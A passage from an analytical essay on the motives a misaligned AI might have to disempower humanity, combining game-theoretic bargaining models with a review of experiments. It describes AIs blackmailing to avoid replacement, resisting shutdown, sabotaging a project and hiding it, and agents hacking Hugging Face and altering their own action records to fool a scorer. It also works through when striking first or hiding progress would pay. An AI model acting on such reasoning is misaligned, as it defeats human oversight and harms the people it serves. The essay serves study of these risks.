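Dam proves that this threshold is below one half for every course of action if an unobserved agent might be near enough to respond by the next step. In the paper's example, the located agent is a known aggressor that attacks at every later step, with a 99% chance of success each time. The deciding agent has a 90% chance of succeeding if it strikes, and a 90% chance of surviving any step without an attack. Over three steps, its expected survival is 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither. Even so, the case for striking is guaranteed to hold, whatever else the agent believes about the others, only if it thinks the chance that any of them will act is at most 44.5%. Over 201 steps, that limit falls to 3.9%.

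Above the threshold, striking may still be the better choice, but the agent has to judge who else might be there and how they would respond. The theorem doesn't favour peace either, since the thresholds for collaborating and for neither striking nor collaborating are also below one half. Collaboration does better only under further assumptions. If the agent knows the located agent completely and assumes no hidden agent would help it, the threshold for collaborating can approach one, while the threshold for striking stays below one half. The theorem does not apply to an agent that knows all but one of its options would destroy it.

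Hidden parties can even make a strike safer for the agent. In another of Dam's examples, striking reveals the agent to a weak attacker. A strong attacker then chooses a different target because the agent may already be gone. The agent expects to survive for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does neither.

Dam's main examples are civilisations, although the paper also mentions open networks of autonomous agents. Treating the deciding agent as a misaligned AI and the located agent as humanity is an analogy, not a result of the model. The analogy suits the threat motive better than the resource motive, because an agent that only wants to survive gains nothing from its target's possessions. AIs that humans have not yet built are a weaker match for the model's hidden agents, which already exist, but a hidden agent that did nothing until a later step would affect the decision in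 much the same way.

If the analogy holds, an AI deciding whether to attack humans would also have to consider hidden AIs, unless it thought they were unlikely to act. Soares's argument assumes that the unknown superintelligence will come from humans, which favours attacking them before they can build it. But if the AI thought another superintelligence was already running and would punish an attack, it would have a reason to leave humans alone.

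The speed of a response matters too. Over seven steps, Dam's threshold for striking the aggressor rises from 39.8% to 76.8% if no hidden agent can respond before the fifth step after the first. Distant civilisations might have that much time before others respond, but AIs on the same computer networks could respond almost at once. Humans might therefore deter an AI by persuading it that other AIs were watching, though it could instead conclude that a rival was close and that it should attack first.

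## Whether agreements can remove either motive

A war between an AI and humans would destroy things that the winner could have used. If both sides know roughly who would win, both would do better to agree to the division that a war would probably produce than to fight. They can split money or electricity fairly easily, but it is harder to agree on who may switch off whom, because that agreement would also change who would win if it broke down.

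### The bargaining range

Goldstein applies the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of war. An AI and humanity dispute a stock of resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the stock and the winner takes the rest. If the AI has a chance *s* of winning, it can expect *s*(1 − *d*) from a war, and humans can expect (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose a peace deal gives the AI a share *x* and leaves humans 1 − *x*. The AI prefers the deal to war if *x* is greater than *s*(1 − *d*). Humans prefer it if 1 − *x* is greater than (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), which means that *x* must be less than *s*(1 − *d*) + *d*. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

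*s*(1 − *d*) < *x* < *s*(1 − *d*) + *d*.

If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of what is at stake, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, and any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. The width of this range equals *d*, the share that war destroys, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The range contains deals that are better than war, but they may be far worse for humans than what they have now. An AI that controls 5% of the resources and has an even chance of winning would rather fight than keep its 5%. To avoid a war, humans would have to give it at least 40%. They can keep less as its chances improve:

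| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least the AI will accept | Most humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

If the AI is certain to win a war, an agreement can leave humans at most the share that the war would have destroyed. At Bangladesh's population density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would need about 4% of the Earth's land. Dividing land as in the last row would not leave enough for everyone now alive.

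### Why resources suit a deal and power does not

The resource motive is well suited to bargaining because humans can hand over resources in any quantity, and more of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose an AI faces no shutdown risk, has a 90% chance of success and would gain 50% more reward by taking over. In the combined formula, with the usual losses of 10*r*, an attempt is worth about 124*r* to it and leaving humans in charge is worth 100*r*. Humans could remove the incentive to attempt a takeover by raising the AI's lawful reward by about 24%. That is less than half of what it would gain by winning, because a deal spares it the losses and the risk of failure.

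If an agreement gave an AI half of the available resources, the AI would still be better off with the other half as well, so the agreement outweighs the resource motive without removing it. Only an AI whose goal can be fully met with limited resources might stop wanting more.

Power is harder to trade because, as Goldstein points out, some bargains change the relative strength of the two sides and so undermine themselves. His example from human conflict is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. An off switch for AI would raise the same difficulty, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker, and humans can then demand new terms.

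Suppose an AI and humans are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, and the AI agrees to an off switch in return for half of the resources. The switch cuts its chance of winning to 10%, so the share it could expect from fighting falls from 40% to 8%. Humans could then cut its share from 50% to 8%, and it would gain nothing by resisting. An AI that expects this would compare 50% now and 8% later with the 40% it could expect in both periods from fighting at once. It would reject the deal if it valued the later period more than about a third as much as the first. Even if humans gave it everything in the first period, it would refuse if it valued the later period about twice as much.

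A dispute over whether an AI may improve itself has the same structure, with humans as the side that would become weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a small improvement would make the AI a little more powerful.

### Preventive attack

A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later. Suppose humans would win a war against an AI with a probability of 0.6 today but only 0.2 later. War destroys 20%, and the later period counts five times as much as the first. If humans fight now, they can expect

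0.6 × 0.8 × (1 + 5) = 2.88.

The most the AI can offer them now is everything, which is worth 1. Once it is stronger, it need give them only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per unit. The deal is therefore worth

1 + (5 × 0.16) = 1.8.

Humans do better by attacking, even though the AI has offered them everything it can offer today.

A human attack leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. The AI can expect 1.92 if humans attack, so it would rather promise them 40% of the later resources, which would give each side 3 in total. But when the time came, the AI could cut the humans' share to 16% without provoking a war. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to reach a deal they both prefer to fighting because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it.

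If humans expect an AI to grow more powerful, they have a reason to attack it, even if it has done nothing wrong and doesn't intend to. An AI that foresees this attack has a threat-driven motive to disempower humans, even if it wants nothing they have. It might attack first or hide its progress.

Whether a deal can prevent an attack depends partly on how quickly humans' chance of winning falls. In the example, humans would attack if they expected that chance to fall below 47% in the later period. Suppose instead that the same resources came in six equal periods, and humans' chance fell by ten percentage points each period until it reached 20%. Attacking immediately would still be worth 2.88 to humans. A deal that gave them everything in the first period would be worth 1, and they would still have a 50% chance of winning in the second period, which would make the remaining five periods worth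 at least 2. The total of at least 3 is more than they would get by attacking immediately, so they would accept the deal. A deal is also possible in each later period.

Goldstein expects AI to cause sudden shifts in power. Models sometimes gain an ability abruptly as they get larger, and an AI that helps to improve AI could speed up its own progress. Sudden shifts in power have often preceded wars between states. Russia completed the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked Russia, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein therefore recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and especially on AI systems that improve AI systems. In the model, these limits would protect the AI as well as humans, because humans would have less reason to attack it.

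### Disagreement about who would win

War is also possible when neither side expects to grow stronger, if they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at *a* and humans put the AI's chance at *b*. The AI will demand at least *a*(1 − *d*), and humans will demand at least (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*). The two demands add up to no more than the whole stock only if

*a* − *b* ≤ *d* ÷ (1 − *d*).

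If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a deal is possible as long as the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 25 percentage points above the humans' estimate of that chance. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance and humans think it has 40%, the AI wants at least 56% of the original total and humans want at least 48%, so no division satisfies both. If war would destroy half of the total, no disagreement about the odds could rule out a deal. If it would destroy only 2%, a gap of just over two points would rule one out.

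Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large gap. It is hard to judge an AI's chances in a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and nobody has fought such a war before. Weapons may affect the two sides very differently. For example, a biological weapon could kill people and leave a data centre untouched. AIs and humans may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

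He also expects humans to be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be more than a docile tool. In the example, people certain of victory would demand at least 0.8, and no deal would then satisfy an AI that thought its chance of winning was above 25%. Even if the AI wanted no extra resources, overconfident humans could still switch it off without offering terms.

Better measurement of AI capabilities would narrow the gap, but it could also reveal a coming shift in power. In the earlier example, humans who expected their chance of winning to stay at 60% would have no reason to attack until a test showed that it would fall to 20%.

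If bargaining fails, the two sides might still agree to limit the fighting. Human enemies often stop at boundaries that both recognise, such as a river, a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein thinks many of these boundaries would be missing, because an AI may have no civilians or cities of its own for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests that humans create some, either by giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if AIs destroyed that city. If a war stopped at such a boundary, humans might lose territory without being disempowered.

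### Why rights against harm may fail

Some of these problems might be easier to solve with many small agreements than with one large one. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, for the sake of human safety, the law should let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

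They start from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company may delete it, retrain it and keep everything it earns. The company has a strong reason to replace even a partly misaligned system, and gets most of the benefit while the rest of humanity shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. In their account, the AI has both motives, since it wants to avoid shutdown and wants the resources that humans would otherwise spend on their own goals.

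Salib and Goldstein represent this situation as a game. For humans, "attack" includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment do not help, because an AI in this game already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

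Giving AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained against their will, while humans go on directing their work, could produce a stable outcome, but only while humans keep exploiting the AIs. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get a payoff of 1,500 and the humans exploiting it 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side gains by changing course. If humans became kinder and left the AI alone, however, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

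The result is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the AI obedient, humans have to give it at least 1,000, and they will exploit it only if at least 3,000 remains for them. Those amounts add up to 4,000, which is more than the attack yields, so no version of the right can produce peace.

Even if a right would make peace better for the AI than conflict, the AI has to believe that the right will last. Whatever the AI gains from the right comes out of what humans could have extracted, so humans always have a reason to withdraw it, and a stronger one if they expect the AI to become more powerful. An AI that expects them to withdraw it has the same incentive to disempower humans as it would without the right.

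### How trade is meant to work

Enforceable contracts create gains that both sides can share. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller owns goods that are worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If nobody enforces the agreement, the buyer does better by taking the goods without paying, and the seller does better by taking the money without delivering, so they don't trade. If a court will enforce it, they trade, and the seller ends up with 3 in money and the buyer with goods worth 3 more than the price.

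No court could enforce a contract in which an AI and humans agreed not to destroy each other, because the court would not survive a serious breach. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. After many such contracts, each side would have gained more than it could have seized. If each round of trade is worth 3 and a successful attack is worth 5,000, trade becomes worth more than the attack after 1,667 rounds.

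This calculation does not discount future rounds. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally mean only that more rounds were necessary. But if each round is worth γ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − γ), which exceeds the 5,000 from an attack only if γ is above 0.9994. With γ at 0.99, the series is worth 300, and each round would have to bring in more than 50, or 1% of the attack's yield, for the series to be worth more than the attack. That might be realistic if a round lasted a year and included thousands of contracts, but the number of contracts alone would not guarantee it.

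Trade must also have no known end if it is to keep the peace. If both sides knew when it would stop, then near the end an attack would be worth more than the remaining trade. Each side would expect the other to attack at that point, so each would have a reason to attack earlier. The expectation that humans will eventually have nothing to sell could therefore weaken the peace long before that happens.

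Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable for a long time, but their argument depends on which resource the AI is shortest of. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people can live without advanced chips and their work frees the AI's chips for tasks it values more. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it would rather let them starve.

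Even when trade is valuable enough, the two sides are in an assurance game, where mutual attack is stable too. Suppose a future of trade is worth *V* to each side. Using the payoffs in the game, a side does better to trade only if it thinks the other will trade with a probability of at least

1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000).

It has to be 99.9% sure if *V* is 5,001, but only about 17% sure if *V* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think law could also help humans show that they intend to trade, by granting AIs rights early, while humans could still dominate them and take everything they produce.

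### Which motive each right addresses

| Right | Effect on the resource motive | Effect on the threat motive |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from deletion and retraining | Little effect | Weakens it if the AI trusts the promise |
| Making contracts | Weakens it, because the AI can buy what it wants | Weakens it indirectly, because humans lose a trading partner if they shut the AI down |
| Owning property | Weakens it, because the AI can keep what it buys | Reduces the fear of confiscation, but not of shutdown |
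| Suing for damage | Little effect | Makes an attack on the AI more expensive, though a deleted AI cannot sue |

Salib and Goldstein would withhold other rights, including self-improvement, unsupervised copying and full privacy. An AI with these rights could quickly become much stronger than humans or hide its strength. Withholding them reduces humans' reason for a preventive attack, but it also makes the AI easier to shut down, since a hidden copy is one of its best protections.

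Trade addresses the resource motive more directly than the threat motive. Take the AI that has a 90% chance of taking over successfully and would gain 50% more reward by doing so. If trade with humans raises its reward by 30% and it faces no shutdown risk, continuing to trade is worth 130*r* and a takeover attempt about 124*r*, so it keeps trading. A 1% shutdown risk per step reduces the value of trading to 65*r*, and the AI attacks. This trade prevents an attack only if the shutdown risk is below about one in 1,900 per step.

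None of these rights removes the threat from rival systems, since a developer could respect every contract with an AI and still build its successor. A promise not to build a successor would be another bargain over power.

### Whether either side would keep its word

Salib and Goldstein cite considerable evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade can also change which side is stronger.

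Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising and a declining state. In their model, removing trade barriers makes the market more valuable, and therefore more worth fighting over. Keeping the barriers can preserve the peace, because a state that starts a war wins only the smaller market. They argue that barriers kept the United States from a trade war with China until China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and that removing them helped cause the trade war that began in 2018.

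In the example of preventive attack, suppose a barrier cut the value of all resources to 40%, and humans who attacked now would be left with it. Attacking would then be worth about 1.15 to them instead of 2.88. If they waited, they would get 0.4 now and 0.8 later, after the AI had removed the barrier, so they would prefer peace. An AI might produce this effect by withholding its most valuable inventions until it no longer feared an attack, but by then humans would depend on its goodwill.

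An AI may stop keeping its agreements once it is strong enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not protect humans from an AI that could defeat them with almost no losses and had no use for their work. They also accept that a less powerful AI might use the money it earned to reach that position. To prevent this, they would ban AIs from improving themselves without human oversight or investing in weapons and political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape human control, not on the immediate harm. These penalties would work only while humans could still enforce them.

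Salib and Goldstein reply that rights cannot make war more likely, because their model already predicts war without them. This reply depends on their assumption that humans and AI start in a prisoner's dilemma. They note that the starting point might instead be an assurance game, in which humans and an AI might have stayed at peace without rights. The extra wealth from rights could then turn a manageable AI into one that no longer needed to cooperate.

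They also suggest ways to make an attack less profitable, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose. In the bargaining model, this raises *d*. Even humans who were sure to lose could hold out for a large share if they could credibly threaten to destroy that much. However, an AI would have a reason to disable the system before attacking, or to build chip factories that the system couldn't reach.

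Yoshua Bengio objects to AI rights because they could prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Salib and Goldstein think people would override the rights if AIs did something frightening enough, such as trying and failing to disempower humanity. This answers Bengio's objection, but it weakens the promise to the AI. If every AI could lose its rights because of one AI's crime, a law-abiding AI would still have to fear being shut down for something it did not do. Giving each accused AI a right to a hearing would help, provided humans could safely leave the AI running until the hearing ended.

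### Deals with an AI that is still weak

Humans would have more to offer a misaligned AI before it could win a war than afterward. Such an AI may be hiding its goals while it waits for better odds. In one of the earlier calculations, an AI's chance of success would rise from 20% to 90% over 20 steps, and it could expect about 70*r* from waiting and then attacking. Suppose its developer offers it permanent protection from shutdown and retraining if it reveals its real goals. If the developer keeps the promise, the AI gets 100*r*. If the developer instead retrains it after the current step, it gets only *r*. The AI would do better to confess if it thought the developer was more than about 69% likely to keep the promise.

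Trading a confession for a promise also shifts power from the AI to the developer. The AI cannot take the confession back, and the developer then has a strong reason to break its promise, since few companies would want to keep running a system that had admitted to planning a takeover. Storing the AI and restarting it once defences had improved would be safer, but the developer would have to keep its promise to restart the AI even if its leadership changed.

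Payment in resources would be easier to arrange for an AI with a resource motive. A developer could put money in a trust and let independent trustees spend it on the AI's goals. Even a modest share of a rich future might be worth more to a weak AI than a small chance of taking everything. But paying AIs to confess takeover plans could attract false confessions, since an AI without such a plan might claim to have one. Developers would have to check each claim, perhaps by asking the AI to show a weakness in their defences that they could confirm.

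Developers would also have to be careful about how they tested such offers, because an AI that knew they often made fake promises in experiments would have less reason to believe a real one.

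## What experiments and incidents show about present AI systems

Developers and outside researchers put AI systems into invented situations where people threaten to switch them off, and record what the systems do. Most of these experiments use language models, which produce text and can operate software if given the tools. The best-known ones could detect only the threat motive, because the people in them own nothing the AI could use. No AI tried to disempower humanity in any of them, and they can show only whether present systems act on similar motives on a small scale.

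### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a language model read a fictional company's emails and learned that a manager planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

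In the main version of the test, the company planned to replace the model and had a new global strategy that conflicted with the model's assigned goal of serving American interests. Anthropic also tested these two pressures separately. Both concern what people might do to the model or its plans, so the experiment could detect a threat motive but not a resource motive.

According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a later rerun of Anthropic's tests, the original models sometimes blackmailed when they faced only the threat of replacement, which hinted at an instinct to survive. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a replication with smaller models, found almost no blackmail unless both pressures were present:

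| Pressure on the model | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of replacement and conflict of goals | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Conflict of goals only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat of replacement only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The threat of replacement had almost no effect on the smaller models unless there was also a conflict of goals, which fits an instrumental motive better than a simple wish to survive. However, a model that was only continuing a dramatic story might also be more likely to add a crime when the story had a second source of tension.

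Anthropic's researchers now favour an explanation of this second kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations in which the model had no tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

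A model that copies a frightened machine from fiction can still do harm. But its behaviour would depend on how closely a situation resembled a story, and the calculations in earlier sections would predict it poorly.

Some evidence suggests that models also respond to their chances of success. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* gave three advanced models a version of the blackmail test that stated the probability of an audit, from zero to 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning included more discussion of the figure. These results could mean that the models weighed the risk of failure, or that they took the mention of an audit as a hint about how they ought to behave.

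Many newer models do not blackmail in this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model has done so since Claude Haiku 4.5. Independent tests broadly agree. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models in scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models did harm in at most 1% of runs, even when the prompt assured them that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2's rates were 94% for blackmail, 98% for leaking and 100% for letting the person die, and safety instructions lowered its rate of harm only to 73%.

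A low rate of misbehavior on a test may not reflect a general change in a model. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those Sonnet had trained on. In the rerun of Anthropic's tests, Gemini 3.0 Pro did worst of five newer models, and in its reasoning it treated the scenarios as puzzles to solve.

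Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for other failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent had objected to a fictional laboratory's plan to remove some of a model's capacity for introspection, and the project's leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

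These agents acted because of what people were about to do to an AI, which resembles the threat motive, but their own operation was not at stake. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, because they deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenario against only a few models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

### Resistance to shutdown

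Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the study, in which thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

Without an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interrupted its work, but in only 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

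The models might have been protecting themselves, or they might have been trying to finish the work they had been set. A team at Google DeepMind tried to find out which, mainly by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro different instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports these results, each from 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Share of runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
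| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the maths task is complete | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but the other 93% were not necessarily sabotage, because the team counted any other action as a failure to comply, including an attempt to hand in its answers early. When Gemini had been told in advance to comply and still did not, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a small independent check on o4-mini, which resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts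 and in none with DeepMind's.

The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. A reader objected in a comment on their post that this misses why the result matters. The reader argued that if a model works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, it is already reasoning as AI risk theorists predicted. In the reader's view, clear instructions override that reasoning for now, but developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful act that might help with a task.

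One of the investigators replied that he thinks the models resisted shutdown because it would interrupt the assignment they were working on, and that this explains all the results. In his view, the experiment provides no real evidence that models have learned in training to preserve themselves whenever they can. Palisade's researchers also think the models were mostly trying to complete the task.

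Much of this dispute is about a drive to survive for its own sake, which the threat motive does not require. An AI with the threat motive should comply with shutdown once its work is finished, as all three models did. The result in DeepMind's final condition therefore counts against such a drive, but it is also what the theory of shutdown avoidance predicts for an AI with a short task.

The other conditions fit the theory less well. If a model resisted shutdown because it believed its user cared more about the maths, it was trying to obey, so its goals did not conflict with anyone's. A misaligned AI would keep resisting after the user had made clear that shutdown took priority. Grok 4 sometimes did so in Palisade's tests, and of these results, its behaviour is the most likely to reflect a threat motive. Thorstad points out that this was one model out of thirteen, in a single kind of task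 where nothing important was at stake.

More recent experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models the opportunity to prevent the shutdown of another AI. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if it had a history of good relations with the other system. Neither survival nor an unfinished task readily explains this, since the model itself was not the one being shut down and the prompts did not stress completing a task. If models regularly protected one another in this way, people could face resistance from AIs that they had no plans to switch off. But the result might also come from stories about loyalty in the model's training data, and researchers could help test that by giving the other system a goal the model opposes.

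### Competition for scarce resources

There is much less evidence about the resource motive. The closest experiment is a simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct* (2025), in which language models control agents on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and it dies when it runs out. It can see nearby energy sources and other agents, send messages, and use 150 units to reproduce. The prompts describe the environment and the possible actions but don't include an instruction to survive.

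When energy was scarce, agents controlled by GPT-4o attacked others in 83.3% of trials. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Unlike the blackmail and shutdown tests, this experiment could detect behaviour resembling a resource motive, because the agents were competing for something they could use.

This experiment is weak evidence about disempowering humans. The victims were other AI agents, and agents died when they ran out of energy, so seeking resources was also a way to stay alive. An attack might also have removed a competitor as well as providing energy. Calling the situation a game had a large effect, which suggests that the model was responding to how it interpreted the situation as well as to how much energy it had.

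Other studies combine the motives in a single choice or score. *Survival at Any Cost* (2025) simulates agents that must choose between preserving themselves and avoiding harm to humans. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a model under pressure chooses between two strategies and gives both the reasoning it would show users and the "true inner thoughts" it would hide. Another AI then judges whether self-preservation decided the outcome. Asking for hidden thoughts may encourage the model to invent a sinister character, and a judge that looks only for self-preservation doesn't record other motives, such as wanting someone's money.

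The 1-to-10 self-preservation scale in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) has a similar limitation. It counts efforts to maintain a model's capabilities along with efforts to keep the model running. A model that refused to give up extra computers could therefore get the same score as one that tried to avoid shutdown. To compare the two motives, a benchmark would need separate scores for what the model tried to take and what it tried to stop people from doing.

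### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This incident is more informative than the experiments in one respect, because the target was a real company and nobody had written a scenario that encouraged the attack.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI to investigate, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

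Many of these agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They already had a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the information would be useful to everyone and because they tended to help their peers.

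The threat motive fits this poorly. Hugging Face's staff were not going to shut the agents down or retrain them, and the agents would have had no reason to attack the company if it had held nothing useful to them. Some agents also took part in experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs doing so. A simple drive to survive would have discouraged this. An agent that valued the group's success could accept the risk, especially if it had little left to lose, and agents recruiting for these experiments often approached others that had almost used up their budgets.

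The scorer threatened the agents' plans because they expected it to disqualify them, so many tried to find ways to deceive it, including by altering the record of their own actions. In the cases METR examined, the agents intended to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But people would rely on the same records to supervise the agents, so deceiving the scorer could weaken human control even if no agent intended that.

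The resource motive fits better, because Hugging Face had information the agents were trying to get. The agents would have had a reason to break in even if the company's staff had been powerless to affect them. But they could copy the information without depriving the company of it, and they were going to use it for a task that would soon end. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they aimed to take lasting control of Hugging Face or stop its staff from making decisions.

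The attack therefore belongs to a third pattern, in which an AI seeks access in order to complete a task. Disempowering humans does not help with such a task unless people obstruct it or it requires lasting control. An agent that needed a company's computers for years would have a resource-driven reason to keep control of them, and one that expected the company to cut off its access would have a threat-driven reason to prevent that. Many of the agents' runs had already ended by the time Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, so the incident provides little evidence of how they would have responded to determined resistance.

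METR's investigation also did not cover that question or how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. To analyse more than a thousand long records, they relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that the report discloses any important omissions. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an online version of the report, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and called for investigators with full editorial independence. The records also include an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join, so the situation did not make every agent behave the same way.

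### Lessons from research on apes

The most detailed criticism of this kind of research, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), predates the Hugging Face attack. It compares studies of AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In one exciting early report, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

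Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think research on scheming has some of the same faults. They say it often relies on striking anecdotes, lacks proper comparison conditions, does not define what would count as scheming, and describes models as though they had human intentions. They do not deny that AI could scheme in future, and they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

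This criticism is especially relevant to tests of the threat motive. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better, it might waver between them, which would not be alarming. A model that has to finish a task and also shut down faces the same kind of conflict. Unless researchers compare the two cases, they cannot tell whether the model gives shutdown special importance or handles all contradictory instructions this way.

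The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal. It therefore shows what a model does without alternatives, but not how often it would choose blackmail if it could make its case to the board. Models can also play many roles, so a model that acts harmfully in a test may be playing a role rather than showing how it would behave elsewhere.

One reply to these criticisms is that a single example can show that a dangerous behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can identify worst cases, but argue that only repeated measurement can distinguish a tendency from an accident. If a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, for example, we have to watch many more of her calls to learn whether she cheats. Another reply is that AI improves too quickly for researchers to wait for every comparison. Summerfield and colleagues accept this up to a point,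 but think the field has favoured speed too heavily.

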